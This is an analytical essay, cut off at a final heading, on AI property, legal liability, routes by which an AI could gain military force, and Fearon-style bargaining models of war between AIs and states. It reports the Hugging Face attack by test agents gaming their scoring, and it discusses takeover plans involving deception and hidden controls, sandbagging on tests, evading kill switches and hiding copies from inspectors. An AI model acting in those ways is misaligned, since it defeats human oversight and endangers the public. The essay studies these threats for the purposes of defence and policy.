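A cryptographic key lets an AI spend money it does not legally own, but the key can give it less control than it appears to. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0* that a traditional account on Ethereum, a large blockchain network, has a single private key. Newer accounts run on smart contracts and can have several keys with different limits. An owner might give an agent a key that can spend up to 50 dollars a day and expires in December, and keep another key that can empty the account. The agent would seem to have its own wallet, but the owner could still take all the money back.

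A court can get at the money in several ways. If a person knows the key, a judge can order that person to hand it over and jail them for refusing. If the coins are at an exchange, the court can order the exchange to freeze them. Issuers of the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens in anyone's wallet. Police can also look for the key. In February 2022, American investigators seized about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex after decrypting a file of keys in a suspect's online storage.

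None of these methods would work on bitcoin whose only key was inside a sealed processor like the one tee_hee_he's makers used. Police could take the machine, but they could not make it sign a payment. If they destroyed it, the coins would stay on the blockchain but nobody could ever spend them. A court could still declare that the coins belonged to a victim. The judgment would not move the coins, but because blockchains are public, exchanges could watch for them and refuse to give the AI ordinary money for them, which would make them much less useful.

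A house is easier. The court can change the land register and send officers to the door, whatever keys the AI holds.

### Property that nobody claims

Courts that obtained the money would also need to decide who should receive it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. If the record of its owner were lost, the program would keep running and its income would accumulate. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a similar problem about AI agents that create other agents without human instructions. He suggests that nobody owns the new agents and worries that people will use this to avoid tax.

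Suppose two services each spend 70 dollars to prepare a tax return. One has an owner, charges 100 dollars and pays 20% tax on its profit, which leaves 24 dollars. The other has no known owner and pays no tax. It can charge 94 dollars and make the same 24 dollars, so it will attract customers from the service that obeys the law.

Fagan would solve this with two old rules of property. Under accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of the thing it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. An AI that people can trace to its maker would therefore belong to the maker, and so would its copies. An AI that nobody can trace, but that runs on a server only one person or company uses, would belong to that user.

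That rule works badly for an untraceable AI on a large cloud service, so Fagan would apply first possession there. Ownership would go to whoever first gained decrypted access to the AI and took custody of it. The new owner would pay tax and have a reason to improve the program. If an AI was harmful but not worth capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

This would risk rewarding people for breaking into other people's AIs, since a thief who erased the ownership records could claim that there had never been any. A public notice and a waiting period, as in many laws on lost property, would give a real owner time to object, though the AI could also move during that time.

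Ownerless property may also be rarer than Fagan's examples suggest. If the creator of an Automaton dies, the program and its 500 dollars would normally pass to the creator's heirs, even if they have never heard of the program. Losing a record does not end ownership, and an owner usually has to intend to abandon something before a finder can keep it. Many legal systems give unclaimed property to the state. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown. In most cases, then, the law already provides an owner, and the practical difficulty is finding the AI and taking control of it.

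### Rights and duties taken separately

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think the usual question of whether an AI is a person has no useful answer. They adopt a version of the bundle theory that Liebman describes, in which an entity owes some duties and other people owe duties to it. They model it on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities often separate the right to use land from the right to sell it. A state could similarly make an AI answerable for harm without deciding whether it was conscious.

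Leibo and colleagues consider an AI that pays for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Because a victim may find no responsible human, they propose treating the AI like a ship. The victim would sue the AI itself, and a court could seize its working funds or "arrest" its core software.

For this to work, the AI must be what they call addressable, meaning that people can identify it, contact it and make it face consequences. They suggest a public register or a cryptographic address. Even with one of these, an AI would be harder to identify than a ship, because a ship has one hull and must eventually enter a port, while an AI can open a new wallet in a second and run in two countries at once.

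Arrest also works because a shipowner wants the ship back and will usually pay to release it. An AI without an owner has nobody to pay for it, so the victim would get only what was in its wallet. Chesterman similarly objects to electronic persons in general because a judgment against one that owns nothing would get the victim no money. Compulsory insurance would help, but an ownerless AI would be the least likely to buy it.

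Courts can already do part of this without calling anything a person. In 1828, the US Supreme Court decided *United States v 422 Casks of Wine*. The case was brought against the wine because that form gave the court power to decide who should have it, not because anyone thought the wine had done wrong. In October 2025, American prosecutors brought a similar case against about 127,271 bitcoin that they linked to fraud. But this kind of forfeiture requires a connection between the property and a crime or another breach of the law. If an ownerless AI deleted a hospital's records by mistake, the hospital might have no such case. A rule like the one applied to the steamship China would give the hospital a claim on the AI's wallet even though no human was at fault.

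The river's legal status suggests a different bundle for an AI. Leibo and colleagues imagine a community whose history and language an AI has preserved for generations, and whose members come to feel they owe it care. A legislature could respond by creating a fund for the AI's upkeep, managed by human guardians, as it might for a river or a temple. The AI would legally own property but have no power to spend it.

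The ownerless trader would need almost the opposite arrangement, in which anyone it harmed could make a claim against its wallet, but it would have no right to keep what was left. The law can hold a ship liable without letting it own anything, so a state would not have to give AIs property rights in order to compensate their victims.

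## How wealth or influence could become military force

A court can order the sale of a house that an AI controls, but the order works only if the officers who enforce it are stronger than whoever guards the house. An AI with money might pay for guards. With more money or influence, it might obtain an army in one of five ways.

| Route | What the AI would need | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring soldiers | Money, weapons, a base and officers who obey it | The local government, arms suppliers and the soldiers themselves |
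| Receiving command from a state | Access to weapons and permission to use them | Commanders, legislators and the company that supplies the AI |
| Hacking | Computing power and weaknesses in other people's systems | Defenders, and whoever hosts the AI's computers |
| Building robots and drones | Factories, parts and electricity | Parts suppliers, and governments that find the factories |
| Allying with a state or faction | Something the ally wants | The ally and the ally's enemies |

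### Soldiers for hire

If an AI paid 1,000 fighters 2,000 dollars a month each, wages alone would cost 24 million dollars a year. The 1 million dollars that Truth Terminal's wallet once held would cover about two weeks of wages. The AI would also have to buy weapons, food and vehicles and find somewhere to keep them. Most governments would arrest the recruits, and legal arms makers generally need official permission to sell. The AI would therefore probably need a country whose government was too weak to stop it or willing to allow it.

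An AI rich enough to pay for an army could not count on the army's obedience. Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the Russian state had paid the Wagner Group, a private army, about 86 billion roubles (roughly 1 billion dollars) in wages and bonuses over the previous year. But Wagner's fighters took their orders from its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. When the defence ministry told them to sign contracts with it, Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied a military headquarters in the city of Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft. Prigozhin turned back only after the president of Belarus helped to negotiate a deal.

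The Russian state lost control of a force it was paying, even though it had prisons and a much larger army. An AI might have only its money and perhaps some secrets it could threaten to reveal, so a captain who took the money and kept the army would have little to fear from it. Niccolò Machiavelli warned human employers in *The Prince* that a capable mercenary captain would seek power for himself.

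An AI might try to do without a captain by paying every fighter directly, giving each small unit its own orders and comparing the units' reports to catch anyone who lied. That would make it harder for one officer to turn the whole force against it. But soldiers under fire tend to follow people they know, and they might choose their own leaders if the AI appointed none. The Russian defence ministry's attempt to bypass Prigozhin also helped set off his mutiny.

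### Weapons that a state hands over

A state could instead give an AI control of weapons it already owned. Warships have for decades carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes two military uses of AI in June 2025. Ukraine trained drones to recognise Russian bombers using photographs of one in a museum, and the drones flew part of their mission on their own before human pilots took over. Twelve days later, Israel used AI to sift intelligence and select targets for drones it launched inside Iran.

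In both operations, people decided to attack and chose the day. An AI would gain military power of its own only if a state let it make those decisions too and then could not take back that authority. A human leader might use an army run by AI to stage a coup, as Davidson and colleagues warn, but the AI would be in command only if it could refuse the leader's orders.

A state might hand command to AI systems partly for speed. If an officer had to approve each strike by a swarm of 1,000 drones and spent ten seconds on each, the last drone would wait almost three hours. An enemy without that rule could attack much sooner. According to a March commentary in Fortune (2026), the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow its AI to be used in lethal autonomous weapons. A supplier that refuses can slow the handover, though a government may be able to find another supplier or build its own system.

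Armies also have some physical control over their weapons because people still load the ammunition and charge the batteries. An AI that disobeyed could fight only with the ammunition and battery charge it already had. That control would weaken if an army automated its depots and repair shops as well as its drones.

International law offers little protection so far. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively harmful. They asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a conference in November 2026, but the group works by consensus, so a single country can block a draft. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. António Guterres, the UN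 secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force yet.

A treaty could require a person to approve every attack, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. A drone that needs human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a country could change the software after the inspectors left.

### Hacking

AIs have made the most visible progress in hacking, which also needs the least money. The largest known example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

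The agents organised without being told to. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking for a way to fool the scoring program. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that traced back to that agent. Some agents took part in experiments that might ruin their own scores because the results would help the rest. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They were trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

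An army also needs a division of labour and members who will take risks for the group, so the agents' behaviour is troubling. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. But the count of messages is more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

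The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). A newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts the following month, according to AISI. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a test that no model had passed before, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks reach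 victims through software or suppliers they trust.

AISI's simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. A real target may defend itself, as Hugging Face did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI's test to keep them running, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended.

Better models might overcome these limits, but hacking would still differ from military power. Soldiers can occupy a power station and keep its workers out, but if a hacker switches it off, the workers can often switch it back on by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours.

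Hackers can still force people to do things. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, paid more than $4 million to criminals who had attacked its computers. An AI could pay soldiers with money extorted this way, or try to take over someone else's armed drones. Hacking may therefore matter most as a first step toward one of the other routes to military force.

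### Robots and drones

An AI with its own robots would not depend on soldiers' obedience. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson estimate how quickly AI could expand physical production. They expect AIs to begin by directing human workers, which might raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology a fully automated industry could build a copy of itself about once a year. If microscopic machines eventually did the building, copying might take only days or weeks. That estimate is by far the most speculative, because it relies on analogies with biology and past falls in costs.

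*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry and reaches a similar figure for full automation, with output doubling roughly every year. At that rate, an AI that started with 10,000 robots and the factories to supply them would have about 10 million robots after ten years. But it would not catch up with states whose own factories grew as fast, and it would have to prevent anyone from closing its factories during those ten years.

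Today's robot industry is far from being able to copy itself. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which can do little useful work. Production has been doubling every six months, but they doubt this will last, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

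The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world's entire supply of these gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Even so, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

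These estimates assume that humans manage the work, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots, so a very capable AI might do better. But any government could see 20 such factories, and the companies that make the gears could refuse to supply them.

Drones are a more realistic weapon for an AI that had to work in secret. The world made about 16 million in 2025, mostly for civilian use. After Russia invaded Ukraine, manufacturers that started in small workshops grew to make more than 2 million small military drones a year. Denain and Rivière think total drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. A workshop is much easier to hide than a car factory, but an AI would still need people to assemble the drones and get explosives, which governments control tightly.

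### A state or faction as an ally

An AI might get protection most easily from a government or rebel group that wanted its money, hacking or help designing weapons. The ally could provide land, electricity and soldiers. The soldiers would answer to the ally's officers, so the AI could rely on them only while it and the ally agreed.

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, brought money and followers to Sudan in the early 1990s, but Sudan made him leave in 1996 under American and Saudi pressure. The Taliban then sheltered him in Afghanistan. They refused to hand him over after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an American-led invasion removed them from power within three months. A host that protected a dangerous AI could face similar pressure. The AI might be harder to expel than bin Laden because it could leave copies behind, but it would need chips, and the host's enemies could block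 imports of them.

The New Atlantis argues that cheap AI drones will weaken governments in places such as parts of Yemen and Pakistan. Warlords, or companies backed by a great power, might take over, as chartered companies once ruled territory with their own armies. They might welcome an AI as a partner. But the essay's main examples are weak evidence of what a small group could do, because they are attacks by Ukraine and Israel, states with strong intelligence services, and Ukraine spent more than a year preparing its attack. The essay also predicts that stronger states will respond with harder borders and much more surveillance, which would make it difficult for an AI's allies to operate in those states.

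A government allied with an AI could lose the ability to end the alliance. Suppose it lets the AI run its air defences and pay its army. If the government later tried to expel the AI, its radars might stop working and its soldiers might go unpaid. The AI would then have the same control through an alliance that another state might have delegated to it.

### Whether numbers could be enough

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies:

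copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

If training takes 10^30 operations and each copy uses 10^14 operations a second, the computers used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year, which is about 32 million seconds. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million. That would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and might soon number in the billions.

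Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would work together against humanity and defers the question of why they would. The assumption matters a great deal because people could otherwise use some AIs to stop others. The agents in OpenAI's test did cooperate without instructions, but they all had the same problem to solve. Their cooperation is evidence that AIs with a common aim can organise themselves, but it does not show that AIs all over the world would share the aim of defeating people.

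Karnofsky answers the objection that people could switch off the computers by arguing that the AIs would wait, as rebels often do, until they had a real chance of winning. Meanwhile they would look for a safe headquarters. They could use deception, threats or payment to get people to rent property for them, or use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do its work. They could also make a deal with a government. From their headquarters they might design weapons or plant hidden controls in robots that people were building for themselves, so they wouldn't need to own factories. Once the headquarters was well enough armed, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states.

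This reply is less persuasive for hundreds of millions of AIs than for a small group. Suppose a chip drawing 1 kilowatt can run ten copies. Then 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as Britain uses on average, which nobody could hide. A secret base with a 1-megawatt supply could run 10,000 copies, about as many as a large company has staff. If chips and software became 100 times more efficient, the same base could run a million, so this limit may weaken over time.

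The AIs would also depend on people, who for now replace chips, cooling pumps and transformers when they fail. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. An AI that seized a data centre might run it for some years, but it could not replace the chips without many suppliers. Until robots could do all this work, an AI that killed or drove away the workers would undermine its own ability to keep running. It could still pay or threaten some of them to carry on.

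### What states could do and what it would cost

In March 2025, a RAND expert told American lawmakers that they needed to plan for AIs that act as independent powers, according to The Washington Times (2025). RAND has since tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI also controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

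The participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. An AI could therefore gain time, or even start a war between states, by making its attack look like someone else's. Many participants also thought that America's current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread widely.

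Officials who know which data centre an AI is using can cut the power there. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also written for RAND, asks what the United States could do at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened the US government's survival. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

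The most extreme option would be to explode nuclear weapons in space so that electromagnetic pulses damaged electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the American mainland with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Data centre walls might protect the computers inside while the pulses wrecked the power grids people depend on. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

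The United States could also try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. This would disrupt banks, emergency services and the armed forces, including the people trying to deal with the AI. It would probably also fail, because the internet cannot be switched off from one place. More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables connect its networks, and many of the companies that run them are outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, are American, so the government might be able to shut that system down. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

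Vermeer's remaining option is to release simpler AI programs, some to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs and others to find and delete it. Nobody knows whether these programs would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of them too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

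In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that AI companies were already building emergency brakes to stop an AI earlier, but that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Such a brake would presumably be most useful while all copies of the AI were still on the company's own computers.

An AI that tried to build an army would become an easier target for states. A program can hide on thousands of rented servers, but it cannot assemble robots or store ammunition there. For that it needs factories, depots and power lines, which satellites can photograph and aircraft can bomb. The AI would be most exposed after it began building these and before it could defend them. During that period, it could be protected by a host state with nuclear weapons, or by human owners who believed the factories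 were theirs.

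## Whether armed AIs and human states would bargain or fight

A state that found an AI's half-built factories could bomb them or offer the AI a deal, such as steady electricity in return for its weapons. Armed rivals usually settle their disputes without a war, because wars kill people and destroy things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars still happen. He set aside leaders who are irrational or who leave others to suffer the harm of their wars, and looked for what could stop two rational governments from reaching a deal.

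### Why a deal usually beats a war

In Fearon's example, two states can split 100 dollars if they agree on the shares. If they don't agree, each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Each would win 50 dollars on average, which leaves 30 after the cost of fighting. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30 dollars. Such splits exist because fighting would waste 40 dollars that the two states could otherwise share.

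More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. If A's share under a deal is x, both sides prefer the deal to war when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Suppose an armed AI and a group of human states are in dispute over the world's computing power and electricity. The AI would win a war with probability 0.1, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the AI and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the humans. Both sides would do better than war under any split that gives the AI between 0 and 0.2. If the AI gets 0.1, each side is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

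Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. This seems reasonable for most governments, which want to keep what they have. But an AI whose goal required half of the world's computing power would have no use for a 20% share, and might prefer a small chance of winning everything.

He also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. An off switch seems hard to divide, since people either can switch the AI off or can't, but they could pay the AI to accept a switch, or the two sides could toss a coin to decide. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of mathematical models, notes that the loser of a coin toss may refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really problems of commitment, meaning that the two sides cannot rely on each other to keep a deal.

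### How a growing AI could provoke an attack

Suppose the two sides must later divide a second prize of the same size, and the AI's chance of winning a war will have risen to 0.8 by then. Whoever wins a war now gets both prizes. The damage from that war lasts, so each side loses 0.1 in each period. If the humans attack now, they can expect 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total.

If the humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize, or 1.0, in the first period. In the second period, war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the AI, so it will accept no less than 0.7, leaving the humans at most 0.3. Peace therefore gives the humans at most 1.3 in total, which is less than they would get by attacking.

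| | Humans' total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack in the first period | 1.6 | 0 |
| Peace without a binding promise | At most 1.3 | At least 0.7 |
| The AI binds itself to take 0.2 per period | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The AI binds itself to take 0.1 per period | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A binding promise would solve the problem. If the AI could commit to taking no more than 0.2 per period, neither side would be worse off than in a war, and at 0.1 both would be better off. But once the AI's chance of winning reaches 0.8, it can demand 0.7, and nothing in the example prevents this. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength. The humans might attack even if they don't fear being attacked, because, as Fearon points out, a declining power attacks to avoid the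 peace it would have to accept later.

Whether the humans would attack depends on how much stronger the AI will become. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.5 and the humans got the best deal available, they would get 0.6 in the second period and 1.6 in total, which is no worse than war. If the AI could instead make a final offer that they had to accept or fight over, they would want to attack now whenever they expected its chance of winning to rise above 0.3.

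A longer future makes the problem worse. If the second period lasted ten times as long as the first, the humans would attack if they expected the AI's chance to rise above 0.32, even if they could count on the best deal. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that when both sides care enough about the future, no concession by a rising power can prevent its rival from attacking, because whatever it gives up today is small compared with what it will be able to demand later.

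Fearon sees this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too fast. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Germany and Austria had no reason to believe it would keep the promise once it was stronger. He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but was not enough to start the war by itself.

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to AI and concludes that commitment problems would be especially severe. He expects AIs to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps much faster once AIs improve other AIs. Russia's army took years to grow, so its rivals had time to find allies or build up their own forces. A state that expected an AI to overtake it within months would have fewer alternatives to an attack.

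### Deals that change the balance of power

Some of the things an AI and a state would bargain over are sources of power, such as Goldstein's examples of an off switch and a right for AIs to improve themselves. Even a limited right to self-improvement would make the AI somewhat stronger in the next round of bargaining. A similar problem arose in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides wanted to avoid.

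Computing power could have the same effect as those islands. Suppose an AI holds a tenth of the world's computing power, and its chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share, or 0.54. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.44 to the AI, so it will not settle for the 0.1 it has. Giving it more would also make it stronger, so it would be satisfied only once it held two-thirds. But war is worth 0.36 to the humans before they give anything up, so they would let the AI hold at most 0.64, and no deal satisfies both sides. Baliga and Sjöström, whose formula this example uses, call the situation Ethelred's trap, after an English king who tried to pay Danish invaders to stay away.

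They also describe how humans could avoid a fight by handing over computing power in small installments, so that the AI always has a reason to wait for the next one. This works if power rises smoothly with resources and the AI can at least promise to stay peaceful until the next delivery. It fails if one installment would suddenly make the AI much stronger, for instance by giving it enough chips to train a far better successor.

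### The advantage of striking first

Another commitment problem arises when each side does better by attacking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.4 if it attacked first and 0.1 if the humans did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. To have no reason to attack, the AI needs a share of at least 0.3 and the humans need at least 0.8. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize removes both sides' reason to attack.

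AI conflict could easily create a temptation to strike first. An AI's secret way into a power company's computers is valuable only until somebody finds and closes it, and an AI that people can switch off might lose everything if they acted first. Fearon doubts that this temptation has often caused wars between states on its own. He thinks it more often leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, so that a smaller mistake can lead to war.

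### When both sides expect to win

The argument so far assumes that both sides agree on their chances of winning. In Fearon's 100-dollar example, if each state felt certain of victory, each would refuse any share below 80 dollars and they would fight. Similarly, if the humans put the AI's chance of winning at 0.1 and the AI put it at 0.5, the humans would offer the AI a share of at most 0.2 and the AI would demand at least 0.4, so no split would satisfy both.

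The two sides can't easily settle who is stronger by comparing evidence, because a side that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other side discounts what it hears. Proving strength can also reduce it. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not have explained its plan to the Russians without making the plan less likely to work. An AI would have the same problem if its strength lay in hacking, because demonstrating a method would show people what to repair.

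Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. Humans and AIs have never fought a war that either side could learn from, germs and poison gas might do nothing to an AI, and researchers have little insight into how AIs reach their decisions. He recognises that these difficulties could make both sides equally unsure, in which case they might still agree. But he expects AIs to analyse evidence differently from humans. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will never be more than obedient tools, and people who see no chance of defeat have no reason to offer an AI anything.

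The second reason seems stronger than the first. Today's leading models learn largely from human writing, so they might judge the odds much as human analysts do. Overconfidence is a more familiar danger, and an AI could encourage it in people by deliberately doing badly on tests. This might protect the AI from an early attack, but it would also lead people to offer it too little. A state also has to know whom to bargain with, and the participants in RAND's exercises could not be sure.

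These arguments do not give a probability of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Nearly every dispute between states involves private information and weak commitments, yet most stay peaceful. Goldstein gives good reasons to think that the risk of war would be higher between AIs and states than between states that know each other well, but the model cannot show how much higher.

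### Why the fighting might be hard to limit

Enemies often limit a war once it has begun. China and the United States, for example, fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's territory. Goldstein represents the choice with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to limit its war too.

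The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can come to expect each other to respect a limit without talking if there is an obvious place to stop, which he called a focal point. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and other weapons. These limits work best when they protect something on both sides. An army may spare enemy cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein fears that an AI would have no cities, civilians or borders, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. Some of its computers might be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing their own citizens.

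He probably overstates this difference for an AI with an army. Humans could agree to spare some of its factories and power lines if it spared their cities. A model trained on human writing would also have learned about borders and the Geneva Convention, so it could recognise the same stopping points as humans. A harder problem is that an AI with copies in many countries might lose little when it lost one site, whereas the deaths of a city's people would be permanent.

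### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes better tests of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems work inside, and war games that include AIs. These measures could help the two sides agree on the odds, but they would not solve the commitment problem. In the two-period example, the humans attack because everyone already knows the AI's chances. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that more information is not always good for peace, because an inspection that reveals weakness can tempt a greedy opponent to attack.

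Capping the growth of AI abilities deals with the commitment problem more directly. If people could hold the AI's chance of winning in the second period at 0.5 or below, they could do at least as well by keeping the peace as by fighting early. The AI might welcome the cap, since it would expect at least 0.4 from peace and nothing from an early war. Fearon similarly notes that a rising state can have a reason to limit its own strength. But somebody would have to enforce the cap on every copy of the AI and every developer, and a country that capped its own AIs could fall behind a rival that did not.

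Goldstein also suggests making AIs more like humans. Developers could separate civilian AIs from military ones, give AIs bodies, or give them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also adapts a 1955 suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard, proposing that the two sides publish price lists that match each human city with a particular computing centre. This would create a clear limit, but it would make the cities hostages. It would deter an AI only if the AI could not easily replace what it lost.

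His last group of remedies is political. States could make AIs citizens, or people could help create a democratic AI state. He relies on research finding that democracies almost never fight one another. He also mentions trade, the remedy he and Salib have developed in more detail. The evidence on democracies comes from countries whose voters can't copy themselves. If every copy of an AI had a vote, the AI could win an election by renting servers to run more copies of itself. If all its copies shared one vote, it might see little reason to prefer elections to force. Votes would also give AIs power, so people who granted them would have to trust AIs not to use that power to demand more.

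Goldstein also suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together. This could make a united AI attack less likely, but it would also make peace harder to negotiate, because no AI could make promises on behalf of the rest.

### Promises that AIs could make

In the two-period example, peace fails because the AI cannot bind itself. Human governments have this problem too, since a new government can repeal what the last one promised. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how advanced AIs could make commitments that humans cannot. Fine-tuning, a form of further training, could change what an AI aims for, and tools for inspecting models could let others verify the change.

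His model has two AIs, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. Before they bargain, each chooses a program that sets its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. A program can depend on the other side's program. Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if he refuses. A human negotiator can announce the same plan, but Bob cannot read the negotiator's mind to check whether it is a bluff.

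The same ability can cause a war. If Alice commits to taking at least 50% of the resource and Bob commits to taking at least 70%, their demands add up to 120%, and neither can back down. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a simpler game in which each side tries to commit to a tough demand and succeeds with probability q. If trying has little downside, both sides try, and war follows if both succeed, which happens with probability q². The risk of war is 25% if q is 0.5, and rises to 81% if better technology raises q to 0.9.

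Conditional programs could avoid some of these collisions, because Alice's program could lower her demand if it was incompatible with Bob's. But if Bob knew this, he would have a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni notes that Alice might respond by refusing to learn what Bob had committed to, so that he would gain nothing by committing first. DiGiovanni adds that this is risky, because Bob might do the same.

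The model covers two AIs, not an AI and a state. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, but Goldstein expects both conditions to be missing. A state would have to check for itself that an AI had changed its goals, and an AI could show inspectors one retrained copy while keeping another elsewhere with the old goals. A sealed processor like tee_hee_he's can limit what an agent's makers do, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists.

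The terms of the promise would also matter to the AI. Humans could later take back its share if it promised to disarm and did so, whereas a promise to take no more than 0.1 in each period would let it keep enough force to defend that share. People might find the promise to limit its share harder to believe, because the AI would still have the means to break it.

### An AI too strong to need a deal

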